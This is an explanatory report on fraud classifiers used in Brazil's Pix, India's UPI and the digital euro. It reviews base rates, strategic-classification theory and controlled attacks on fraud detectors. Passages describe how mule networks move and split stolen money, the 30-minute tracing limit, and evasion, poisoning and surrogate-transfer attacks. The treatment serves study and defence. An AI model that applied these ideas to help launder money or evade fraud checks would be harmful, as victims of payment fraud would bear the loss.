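# How Fraud Networks Adapt to Fraud Classifiers Run by Central Banks and Payment Systems

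## Who runs fraud classifiers in payment systems, and how they work

A fraud classifier is a statistical model that scores how likely a payment or bank account is to be fraudulent. Card companies and commercial banks have long run such models on their own customers. In recent years central banks and the operators of national payment systems have started to build, host or require them, largely because transfers between bank accounts now arrive within seconds and are hard to recover. The Reserve Bank of India has built a model that scores accounts, Brazil's central bank keeps a directory in which banks mark suspected fraudsters, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has hired a company to score payments in its planned digital euro. Fraud networks can respond by forwarding stolen money sooner, splitting it over more accounts, or moving to banks with weaker checks.

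A payment rail is a shared system that moves money between banks, such as UPI in India or Pix in Brazil. An instant payment reaches the payee within seconds, and the sender's bank normally cannot reverse it. Here, "payment provider" means any bank or other firm that holds customers' accounts and connects them to a rail.

### From the victim to cash

Pix, Brazil's payment system, is the easiest one in which to follow a single fraud, because the central bank publishes monthly figures on stolen money and how much of it is recovered. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) uses those figures to build an open simulator of Pix and also describes the real system. A payer enters a key or scans a QR code, the payer's provider debits one account, the payee's provider credits another, and the transfer settles through the central bank in seconds. After that, the payer's provider cannot take the money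 back. Pix carried 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025, averaging R$414 each.

A caller who poses as bank staff might talk a customer into sending R$1,000. The customer logs in on their own phone and approves the transfer, so it passes checks on passwords and devices. The money lands in a mule account, which receives the proceeds of fraud and passes them on. Some holders of mule accounts are unsuspecting people whom criminals lure with promises of easy money, and others act under coercion, according to *MuleHunter.ai*, a project page of the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of India's central bank.

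The money then moves on within minutes. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a real case from a Brazilian central bank training presentation, in which five victims paid into four mule accounts. Two to four minutes after each payment arrived, the money went to a single hub account, and from there to about twenty others. The network moved R$863,000 through four hops in under five hours. At the end of a chain like this, someone takes the money out of the payment system, typically by withdrawing cash, and payment data no longer show where it goes.

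The victim's remedy is much slower. Brazil's Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED), which returns money lost to fraud over Pix, starts when the victim complains. Zeimarani and colleagues used the central bank's complaint statistics to set the delays in their simulation, where about a third of victims complain after a median of 20 minutes and the rest after a median of five days. Notice then takes one to three minutes to get from the payer's provider to the payee's, which blocks whatever the account still holds. In 2025 the MED returned 9% of the value in cases that providers accepted as fraud. Another 52% was not returned because the account was empty, and 30% was the unreturned part in cases where victims got only some of their money back.

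*Voto 105/2025–BCB* (2025), a proposal by the responsible director to the board of Banco Central do Brasil, describes the rapid scattering of money into further accounts as quite common and notes that the MED reached only the first account. Since May 2026 the bank's directory has also been tracing money beyond that account, at first in a minority of cases. *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), the bank's slides for payment providers, illustrates the hoped-for result with a victim who has lost R$1,000. The first account is empty, but three accounts further down the chain yield R$200, R$50 and R$750.

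This kind of tracing needs a time limit after which an outgoing transfer no longer counts as the same money. A working-group presentation from Banco Central do Brasil (2022) set the limit at 30 minutes after arrival and recommended keeping it adjustable in case later studies of fraudsters' behaviour supported a change. The designers seem to have expected that a network that learned the limit might wait until it had passed before moving the money.

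Because so little can be recovered afterwards, the useful decisions come just before a transfer settles or just after it arrives. In Brazil, the payer's provider may hold a suspicious payment before settlement for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. Once the money arrives, the payee's provider may freeze a credit it suspects for up to 72 hours. The payer's side tends to concentrate on protecting victims and the payee's side on finding mules, according to *Enhancing cross-border payments* (2026), a report by the PIE task force, an industry group that works with a committee of central banks.

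### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

When a customer sends a payment, the payer's provider can draw on its own records and on data from the payment system. Its own records show the amount, the hour, the device, the customer's history over the last 90 days and whether the customer has paid this payee before. In Brazil, the provider also queries the central bank's directory, the DICT, which returns the age and type of the payee's account, the number of payments settled over the last 90 days and 12 months, any fraud markers from other providers and any open fraud reports. These inputs are called features in machine learning. A classifier for mule accounts uses features that describe an account's conduct over weeks or months. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a report on an experiment with simulated payments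 known as Project Hertha, lists several such signs, including money that moves on rapidly, round amounts, a newly opened account and an abrupt change in behaviour.

Besides features, a model needs labelled past cases to learn what fraud looks like. The labels come from complaints that providers have upheld, reports to the authorities and police intelligence. The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts* reports, for example, that India's Innovation Hub agreed in May 2026 to use suspect identifiers from a national registry at the home ministry's cybercrime centre to strengthen its mule-account model. Training then searches for the combination of features that best separates the labelled frauds from everything else. One common method, gradient boosting, adds up a few hundred small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For a new payment, the sum of the trees'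 outputs gives a score.

Fraud labels arrive late and are incomplete. A Pix victim has 80 days to contest a payment, and fraud that nobody reports stays in the data as a legitimate transfer. A provider that refuses a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, a problem known as selective labels. A model's training data therefore describe fraud from weeks or months ago, and only the part that got through or that someone confirmed, which gives an advantage to networks that have since changed their methods.

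The provider sets thresholds to turn the score into a decision. A payment that scores below the first threshold goes through. Staff review payments above it, and the provider may block those above a second, higher threshold. In Brazil, a held payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it by the end of the holding period. How a provider staffs its reviews can matter as much as the model. In one test in *PixSim*, 52% of alerts under a fixed rule expired unread when analysts worked evenly round the clock, but 2% did when the same number of working hours followed the daily pattern of alerts. Blocking a payment immediately avoids the queue, but then no reviewer can catch the mistake if the customer is honest.

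### Why most alerts are false

Four quantities describe how well a classifier performs, and people often confuse them. In the invented example below, 100 of one million transfers are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all transfers that are fraudulent, here 100 out of 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of fraudulent transfers that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate transfers that it wrongly flags, here 1,000 out of 999,900, or about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged transfers that are fraudulent, here 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%. So 25 of every 27 alerts are false, even though the classifier catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags only about 0.1%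 of legitimate transfers.

The cause is rarity, and a short formula shows how it works. If *p* is prevalence, *r* recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the same classifier (*r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.001) screened a population in which 1% of cases were fraudulent, its precision would be 89%. In its simulated data, the BIS Innovation Hub used that 1% rate for illicit accounts and 0.04% for illicit transactions, which is one reason flagging accounts can look much more accurate than flagging payments.

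Real prevalence on Pix is lower still. Providers accepted fraud complaints on 0.0056% of transfers in 2025, and at that prevalence the classifier in the table would have a precision of about 4%. For half of its alerts to be right, it could flag no more than about one in 22,000 legitimate transfers. The model that Zeimarani and colleagues trained on simulated payments had a precision of about 6%. True prevalence is higher than 0.0056% by an unknown amount, because some victims never complain. Pix handles 5.94 billion transfers a month, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean almost six million wrongly flagged payments a month.

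Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. When the Project Hertha team flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts in its simulated data, 5% of the flags were wrong. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% were wrong. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this 73% a "false positive rate", but it is a share of alerts, not of legitimate accounts, so it means a precision of 27%. The industry often uses the term this way too. In a 2024 pilot by Pay.UK, which runs Britain's retail payment systems, detection improved by 40% on average "at a 5:1 false positive rate". That usually means five false alerts for each true one, or a precision of about 17%. The ratio alone does not show how many honest customers the system flagged in total.

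### Three arrangements, and who decides in each

Few central banks block payments themselves. According to the PIE task force, private firms generally identify potentially fraudulent payments, and they do so at their own risk. The term "regulator-deployed classifier" therefore covers several arrangements, three of which matter most.

A central bank may build a model that commercial banks then run on their own accounts. India is the leading example. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub developed MuleHunter.ai after banks reported that their fixed rules for spotting mule accounts gave many false positives and missed many mules. The model assigns each account a probability of being a mule. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2026) states that each bank decides what to do after its own assessment and further checks on the customer. Two banks could therefore get the same score for similar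 accounts, and one could freeze its account while the other leaves its account open.

The payment system's operator may instead score payments itself, or keep a shared directory with fraud markers on accounts. EBA Clearing, a company that runs two pan-European payment systems, scores transfers across its network but, according to the PIE task force, lets its members decide how to act on the scores. India plans a platform that would give banks a real-time risk score for each transaction. The ECB's *Fraud prevention and detection* (2023), a set of slides on the digital euro, sets out three degrees of central involvement. In the lightest, the ECB and the euro area's national central banks would write fraud rules and handle no customer data. In the middle one, a central service would analyse fraud after the event, and in the heaviest it would score each payment before settlement. The ECB preferred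 the heaviest for the long term, but specified that intermediaries "shall always make the final decision" to reject, hold or release a payment.

The same division appears in later documents. The ECB's *Digital euro* (2024), a tender notice, describes a mechanism to support providers by adding a central view to their own. American Banker's *Europe's central bank taps Feedzai for digital euro fraud shield* reports that Feedzai, which won the tender, will score every payment, and that providers will have to use the score alongside their own controls when they approve or decline a payment. They may still overrule it.

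Brazil comes closest to making fraud decisions centrally. The payee's provider places the fraud marker on its own customer, and the central bank's directory shows the marker to every other provider, which can use it in their anti-fraud systems but don't have to act on it. When a victim complains and the payer's provider opens a recovery, the directory traces the money. In the standard version of the procedure, an algorithm in the directory picks out the transfers most likely to lie on the money's path. Each provider notified of one of these transfers must immediately block the sum, up to the balance in the account, and has up to seven days to accept or reject the notice. The provider still decides whether its customer is a fraudster, but the algorithm determines whose money is frozen in the meantime.

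In the remaining arrangement, the regulator requires each provider to run its own detector and supplies neither a model nor a score. The Philippine central bank gave banks and e-wallets a year to install automated systems that monitor payments in real time and block fraudulent ones, according to ABS-CBN's *Banks, e-wallets given a year to comply with fraud management system*. Banks there may also hold money in a recipient's account on their own initiative when their system flags a transaction, the Inquirer newspaper reports. The European Union is taking a similar course with its new Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text strengthens the duty to monitor transactions and extends it to real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force,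 according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. In this arrangement the provider chooses the model, sets the threshold and makes the decision, and the regulator influences the system through what it counts as adequate.

Under the third arrangement, a fraud network faces a separate detector at each provider and can look for the weakest. A shared model reduces this variety, though thresholds still differ between banks, and a trick that lowers the score at one bank may well lower it at all of them.

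### Adaptation and ordinary change

Classifiers tend to get worse over time even if fraudsters change nothing. Customers start paying rent by instant transfer, shops adopt QR codes, or a new public holiday shifts the spending peak, and the relationship between the features and fraud no longer matches the training data. Statisticians call this concept drift. Adaptation refers only to fraudsters changing their methods because a control has made the old ones less profitable. Fraudsters also change methods for unrelated reasons, such as a new scam that pays better. All of these can produce the same symptom, a model that catches less fraud than it used to.

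In Brazil, the number of accepted fraud complaints on Pix fell by 11% between the 2025 average and February–April 2026, while their total value rose by 0.9%. Full refunds became 32% less common, and their average value rose from R$604 to R$1,574. These figures do not establish that fraud networks moved towards fewer, larger thefts, because over the same months customers had begun to lodge complaints directly in their banking apps, and only some providers had switched to the new recovery procedure. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that the figures are consistent with these changes, with a shift in the types of fraud, and with a shift in which complaints providers accept, and they do not choose among these explanations.

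Comparing banks with and without a control gives stronger evidence of adaptation. British banks introduced Confirmation of Payee at different times. It checks that the name a payer types matches the account holder's. According to the PIE task force, fraudsters shifted to institutions that did not yet have it. Ordinary drift in fraud patterns would not be expected to depend on which banks had the check. The task force gives no figures for the shift, so the example is evidence that fraudsters adapt but does not show how much.

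Evidence on how fraud networks adapt comes from several different kinds of work. Theorists work out what people will do when they know a classifier is judging them and can change their data at a cost. Other researchers attack fraud detectors under controlled conditions, which shows what an adversary could do but not what criminals actually do. Tests on simulated or released payment data can be repeated and have known answers, but simulated fraudsters may behave too simply. Measurements of drift in real payments show how fast models decay, but usually not why. Central banks and operators publish results from live systems, where changes in reporting and in the rules can look like changes in crime. Police, journalists and researchers who follow the networks get closest to their motives, but they work from a small and unrepresentative set of cases. Records of people whose accounts providers held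 by mistake show the harm tighter controls cause, and the rules on appeal determine how many of those mistakes are corrected and fed back into the labels.

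## Theory: what happens when the people being classified respond

A classifier works on new cases only as far as they resemble the ones it learned from. People who know that a model is classifying them can change their behaviour until it no longer resembles those cases. Computer scientists have built mathematical models of this since the early 2000s, mostly with spam filters, lending and university admissions in mind. The models show when a classifier's owner can anticipate the response, when retraining catches up with it, and who ends up worse off. Few of these models concern payments, where several of their assumptions fail.

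### A game between a classifier and an adversary

An early formal treatment, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), models a game between a classifier's owner and an adversary who sends malicious cases, such as spam emails. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and loses far more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting spam through. The adversary can alter any feature of its malicious cases, at some loss to itself, while legitimate senders change nothing. For each malicious case, the adversary looks for the changes that would get it past the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from a successful delivery.

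The classifier's owner can use this to work out which emails may be disguised spam. For each innocent-looking email, an adversary-aware classifier adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that the adversary would have disguised as that one, then compares the total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote it. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the adversary could add up to 20 harmless words to each email, the same filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and wrongly blocked no legitimate emails, while the standard filter blocked two. It did less well when the adversary replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam emails compared with the standard filter's 408.

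These results overstate the defender's advantage, because the aware filter knew the adversary's costs, budget and method. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, with the adversary relearning the filter's behaviour after every round. The adversary padded its spam with the most innocent-looking words, so the next filter treated them as signs of spam. The adversary then dropped those words, and the filter after that treated them as innocent again. Performance kept swinging between two levels. A payment classifier could go through the same cycle if mules began buying groceries from their accounts before receiving stolen money, and stopped once the classifier had learned the pattern.

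### When everyone can adapt

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, let everyone adapt, including people who deserve a good result. They call the two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* may then present altered features *x′*, and picks the *x′* that maximises

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

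where *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of moving from *x* to *x′*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so a rejected person moves only if some accepted *x′* costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, and chooses *f* knowing how they will reply.

An invented example shows how Jury, here the operator, should set a rule on account activity. Suppose that accounts with at least 90 days of genuine activity are safe and younger ones are not. Clearance is worth 3,000 to the account holder, and each day of staged activity costs 100. If the operator publishes a 90-day rule, everyone with more than 60 genuine days will stage the rest, because the missing days cost less than 3,000. The operator does better with a 120-day rule. Holders with at least 90 genuine days can still reach 120 for 3,000 or less, while anyone with fewer would have to spend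 more than clearance is worth. In theory, the 120-day rule therefore classifies every account correctly.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of cost functions they call separable, an algorithm using this kind of anticipation can learn from labelled examples a classifier whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the cost assumptions were partly wrong and there was only a little gaming.

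Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they imply that, for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other has zero cost in at least one direction. That is plausible for a single measure such as active days, since looking less active takes no effort, but less plausible for a mixture of features. A mule account may incur a cost both for looking busier and for passing money on more slowly.

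### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Hardt's Jury moves once, whereas payment operators retrain, and their new data already contain responses to the previous model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this loop. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the cases that arise once the operator has deployed it. A model θₛ is a stable point if

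θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on a case *Z*, and E is the average over cases. The model θₛ is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Suppose an operator reviews every transfer above a limit and, at each retraining, moves the limit to the typical size of recent fraudulent transfers. When the limit falls, the fraud network makes smaller transfers, but it reduces their size by less than the limit fell because smaller transfers require more accounts. If its typical transfer is 300 plus half the current limit, a limit of 1,000 leads to transfers of 800, so the next limit is 800, then 700, then 650, approaching 600. At 600, the typical fraudulent transfer is also 600, so retraining no longer changes the limit. The model is then stable because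 it fits the fraud that occurs under it, but the network is still stealing money, possibly a lot.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, with a constant β that limits how quickly its slope changes. It must also curve upwards everywhere by at least γ. Finally, ε, the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model's parameters, must be below γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the example with the review limit, the distance to 600 halves every time. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable model is close to the best one the operator could have chosen by anticipating the response, and it gets closer as ε gets smaller.

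Dropping any one condition can make retraining fail. In the simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 indefinitely. A fraud network that always switched to whichever of two payment types the current model rated less risky would make successive models alternate in the same way.

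When people respond as in Hardt's game, ε depends on how easily they can adapt. In the simulated loan market that Perdomo and colleagues built, applicants change their features more when doing so is easy, which makes ε larger. Retraining is therefore most likely to settle where adapting is hard, and less likely to settle against a network with a ready supply of cheap accounts. The theorem also doesn't cover the boosted decision trees common in fraud detection, whose splits can change abruptly when the training data change slightly.

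### Who pays for a stricter threshold

The 120-day rule sorted everyone correctly but cost some honest people money. An account holder with 100 genuine days would have passed a 90-day rule at no cost but now has to pay 2,000 to stage 20 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average of this cost over everyone who deserves acceptance. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, any classifier more accurate than the ordinary one, which ignores gaming, also imposes a larger burden. An operator could set the threshold at 100 or 110 days, tolerating some gaming to reduce the cost to honest customers. The paper also suggests raising a threshold gradually, since people need time to learn how to game it.

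The burden can fall unevenly. In a case study of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They then assumed a fixed cost for raising a score by one point and found that, at every cost they tried, a higher threshold widened the gap between the two groups' costs of qualifying. Because these costs are assumed, the study shows the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

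Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, ask what happens when one group can adapt more cheaply than another and a single rule must serve both. In the account example, let an extra day of activity cost 100 for a low-cost group and 300 for a high-cost group. The high-cost group can afford at most ten staged days, so the right rule for its members is 100 days, while the right rule for the low-cost group is still 120. Every rule from 100 to 120 days makes mistakes with at least one of them:

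| Published rule | Undeserving holders it clears (low-cost group) | Deserving holders it rejects (high-cost group) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | those with 70–90 genuine days | none |
| 110 days | those with 80–90 genuine days | those with 90–100 genuine days |
| 120 days | none | those with 90–110 genuine days |

Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. Every rule worth considering accepts undeserving members of the group that can adapt more easily, rejects deserving members of the group that finds adapting harder, or does both. In payments, the first group plausibly includes networks that prepare accounts in bulk. The second might include people who are paid in cash, or who have recently arrived in a country and have no banking history. Their obstacle may be lost working hours or missing documents rather than a fee.

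Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the high-cost group backfires. Suppose the operator chose the 100-day rule to clear every deserving holder, and a subsidy then cuts the high-cost group's price per staged day from 300 to 200. The group's deserving members can now afford 15 staged days, so the operator can raise the rule to 105 days without shutting any of them out. A member with 95 genuine days used to buy five days for 1,500 and now has to buy ten for 2,000. Low-cost holders who need extra days also pay more. Only the operator gains, by clearing fewer undeserving holders.

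### What it costs to replace a mule account

In all these models, a person keeps the same account and changes how it looks. A fraud network can also abandon the account and get another one, so detection becomes one of its running costs.

In an illustrative case, each undetected transfer yields 50,000 and a replacement mule account costs 10,000. The classifier catches each transfer with probability *p*, and when it does, the network loses both the money and the account. The expected number of successful transfers before the first catch is (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The expected yield per account is therefore 50,000(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is more than the 10,000 replacement cost as long as *p* is below 5/6, or about 83%. If the classifier caught 80% of transfers, the network would still take in an average of 12,500 for every 10,000 it spent on accounts.

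More generally, if a transfer yields *Y* and an account costs *k*, the scheme breaks even at *p* = *Y*/(*Y* + *k*). With *Y* fixed at 50,000:

| Cost of a replacement account | Detection rate at which the scheme breaks even | Expected profit per account at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91% | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 40,000 |
| 25,000 | 67% | 25,000 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 33% | −50,000 |

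An operator whose classifier catches 70% of transfers could try to catch more than 83%, but with the same model that means lowering the threshold and flagging more honest customers. It could instead try to raise the price of an account to 25,000, at which point catching 70% is enough. Stricter identity checks would raise the price, and so would a waiting period before a new account can receive large sums. But honest newcomers have to pass the same checks, and they may well have the most trouble passing them.

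Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that catching a transfer stops the money, but a bank often freezes a mule account after the money has moved on. If a freeze saves only a share *s* of the last transfer, the expected yield per account becomes 50,000 × [(1 − *p*)/*p* + 1 − *s*]. When *s* is 80% or less, the part that escapes covers the price of the next account, so the scheme at least recovers its costs even if the classifier catches every transfer. Brazil's 9% recovery rate suggests that a freeze may save little once a payment has settled, although that rate comes from victims' complaints rather than classifier alerts.

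The detection rate *p* is also unlikely to stay constant. A classifier that uses an account's history may become more likely to flag the account with each transfer, while a network that learns what triggers a freeze can bring *p* down. The price of accounts may rise if the network uses them up faster than it can replace them. The calculation leaves out the wages of the people who call victims, the mules' share and the risk of arrest.

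Zeimarani and colleagues model the accounts in more detail. In their simulator, a block or a fraud notice only sometimes retires a mule, and when it does, the ring draws a replacement from a reserve. Six first-layer accounts feed one hub, which passes money on in batches that mix several victims' funds. Losing the hub would therefore hurt such a ring more than losing a first-layer account. A model that gives every account the same price cannot represent this difference.

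### Banks and fraudsters in a simulated payment system

Banks also make choices, and their incentives may differ from their customers'. *Fraud Risk Mitigation in Real-Time Payments* (Mayo, Grabill and Wellman, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) simulates four banks, 200 customers and one fraudster who makes payments out of customers' accounts. Each bank sets a limit on the size of real-time payments, anywhere from zero to no restriction, and spends nothing, 1,000 or 3,000 units on detecting real-time fraud. Its payoff is what it earns from deposits and payment volume, minus its spending on detection, a fifth of the value of payments it wrongly cancels, and any fraud losses it is liable for.

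The fraudster chooses whether to use only real-time payments or any payment type. It also chooses whether to target the bank with the highest limit, the bank where it has succeeded most, or a random mixture of the two. Customers follow fixed rules. Mayo and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each combination of strategies they tested and used the average payoffs to look for Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They repeated this in nine settings, which combined three levels of bank liability for real-time fraud with three levels of customer demand for real-time payments.

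Liability mattered more than demand. Banks with no liability for real-time fraud set no limits and bought no detection. Banks with half the liability tended to use one of these defences, and banks with full liability were more likely to use both. The fraudster kept to real-time payments until banks used both defences, and then began to use slower payments as well. It mostly returned to banks where it had succeeded before. As defences tightened and more attempts failed, it targeted more victims. At least a third of customers had their accounts misused in every equilibrium, and as many as 80% did when banks were strictest.

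The simulated fraudster knows nothing about how the detectors work and learns only from which payments get through, which is realistic. British fraudsters likewise moved to banks without name checks. But the detectors are right with a fixed probability regardless of what the payment looks like, so the fraudster can change targets and payment types but cannot disguise a payment. The model also leaves out mule accounts.

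Mayo and colleagues also conclude that the banks' defences barely affect customers. That conclusion does not carry over to live systems, because even the most expensive real-time detector in the model wrongly cancels 19–28% of the honest payments it checks, which is far too high a rate for a live system to work.

A regulator that wants banks to pool what they know faces a related problem. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model banks that train a joint detection model without sharing customer data. A bank that reports risk honestly may face costly investigations, while its competitors share the benefit. If competition is intense enough, banks understate risk, and the joint model can perform worse than the models each bank would have trained alone.

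In simulations calibrated to Ni and colleagues' model, compulsory sharing reached 56% of the best achievable welfare, barely more than the 54% that banks reached by working separately. Paying banks according to how well their reports matched outcomes confirmed later raised the figure to 87%. Ni and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, based on synthetic transactions. Still, a central bank that builds a shared model has reason to ask whether banks gain anything from giving it honest labels.

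### Where the assumptions fail in payments

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Contestant knows the classifier before responding. Operators of payment classifiers do not normally publish their models, and Lowd and Meek had already called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But they also showed that an outsider can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them. Hardt and colleagues also consider secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can infer them from the classifier's decisions.

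A fraud network risks a card or an account each time it tests a classifier to learn which payments it accepts. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fraudster could test a model with a batch of stolen cards, losing some to blocks, until they can tell which payments get through. Researchers have measured how many attempts this takes in laboratory attacks. Because each attempt puts a card or an account at risk, raising the price of accounts also makes probing more expensive.

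Keeping a classifier secret is harder on honest customers than on fraud networks. A network with hundreds of accounts learns from every freeze, whereas someone with a single account learns about the classifier only when it stops their own money. Theorists have studied the "price of opacity", roughly the accuracy a classifier loses when people have to guess how it works. According to the review of earlier work in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), releasing part of the information can improve accuracy. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that full secrecy can hurt institutions as well as the people they judge.

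The models also differ in who adapts. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, only the adversary does, while in Hardt and colleagues' model, everyone, honest or not, responds strategically. Payments are probably closer to Dalvi's case, since most honest customers do not know that a model is scoring them. The difference matters because the 120-day rule is accurate only if deserving holders make the effort to reach 120 days. If they carry on as usual, the rule rejects everyone with between 90 and 120 genuine days. Because mule accounts are so rare, even this narrow band could contain far more honest people than criminals.

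Operators don't know what adaptation costs either. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that they do. Its learner can't see people's true features or their costs, which may differ from person to person, so it improves its classifier round by round by observing how people respond. This is closer to an operator's position, but the method still assumes that each person responds as well as possible to the current classifier. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do this in practice. Some networks may come close, because they can compare results across many accounts.

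Fraudsters cannot change all the data a classifier uses. Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraud models rely heavily on features computed from an account's past transactions, which limits what an attacker can do. A criminal who takes over a victim's account has to make payments that fit its history to avoid standing out. A newly bought mule account has little history for a payment to contradict, but its newness may raise its fraud score.

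The results on retraining assume that the same model always produces the same data, and that the operator sees the true label of every case. But fraud networks remember what they have learned, so a model that worked last year may do worse when an operator brings it back. Labels can also arrive late. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, describe short bursts of payment fraud that can cause losses before the next retraining. Two of the three work at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

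Enforcement further limits the data. In the game that Ni and colleagues describe, launderers watch which transfers the regulator freezes and respond by splitting payments, changing their timing or route, and replacing accounts. Each freeze stops a loss but also removes the account from the data, so the regulator can't learn from its later transfers. A bank could leave a suspected mule account open for a few days to see where the money goes, but victims may lose any money they pay into it in the meantime.

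## Controlled attacks on fraud detectors

Several research groups have built fraud detectors, or borrowed a bank's, to attack them. They decide what the attacker knows and is allowed to change, disguise a set of frauds, and count how many get past the detector. Most of the techniques come from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

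Most of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the cases that a trained model classifies. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the model's training data. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues judged poisoning very difficult in payments, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data and even many fraudsters working together could hardly add enough transactions to sway a model. Paladini, Monti and colleagues nevertheless designed poisoning attacks suited to fraud data and studied countermeasures in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*.

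### Why a payment is harder to disguise than a picture

Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel, but a fraudster usually controls only part of the data a bank's model scores. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual two steps. The bank first combines the new payment with the customer's earlier ones into features such as the number of payments in the last day or the average over a month. The model then scores the combined record.

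An attack borrowed from image recognition alters the combined record directly and may produce a record that no payment could create. Suppose a customer has paid out 800 this month and a thief wants to send 500, which brings the monthly total to 1,300. The attack might produce a record that the model would accept, with a payment of 500 and a monthly total of 900, but the thief cannot create that record.

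The thief often cannot see the card's payment history either. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features of a card payment by whether the thief can choose or see them. The thief chooses some, such as the amount, and can see but not change others, such as the card's brand. The rest, such as earlier payments with the same card, are normally hidden. Malware on the victim's device could reveal them, but infecting a device takes more work than stealing a card. Some detectors also use the history of the shop's payment terminal, so the thief would have to control the terminal as well.

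Thieves also get few attempts, because each one risks a card or an account, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can query it thousands of times before using the finished picture. A thief therefore has to weigh learning more about the detector against stealing with what they already know, which computer scientists call the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

Researchers disagree about how much human reviewers matter. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, try to avoid changing the fields that reviewers check, much as image attacks try to avoid visible changes. *FRAUD-RLA* considers this unnecessary because reviewers see only the payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. That is true of payments that the model clears, but a flagged payment still has to get past a reviewer.

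### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its features and trained parameters, as a bank insider might. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the general method, such as how the bank turns past payments into features, but does not have the trained model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output. Some black-box attacks need the risk score, but a fraudster normally learns only whether a payment went through.

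An attacker without access to the bank's model can train a surrogate model on similar data and look for fraudulent transactions that it accepts. The attack works if the bank's model accepts them too, which is called transfer. This can happen because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, even when their designs differ.

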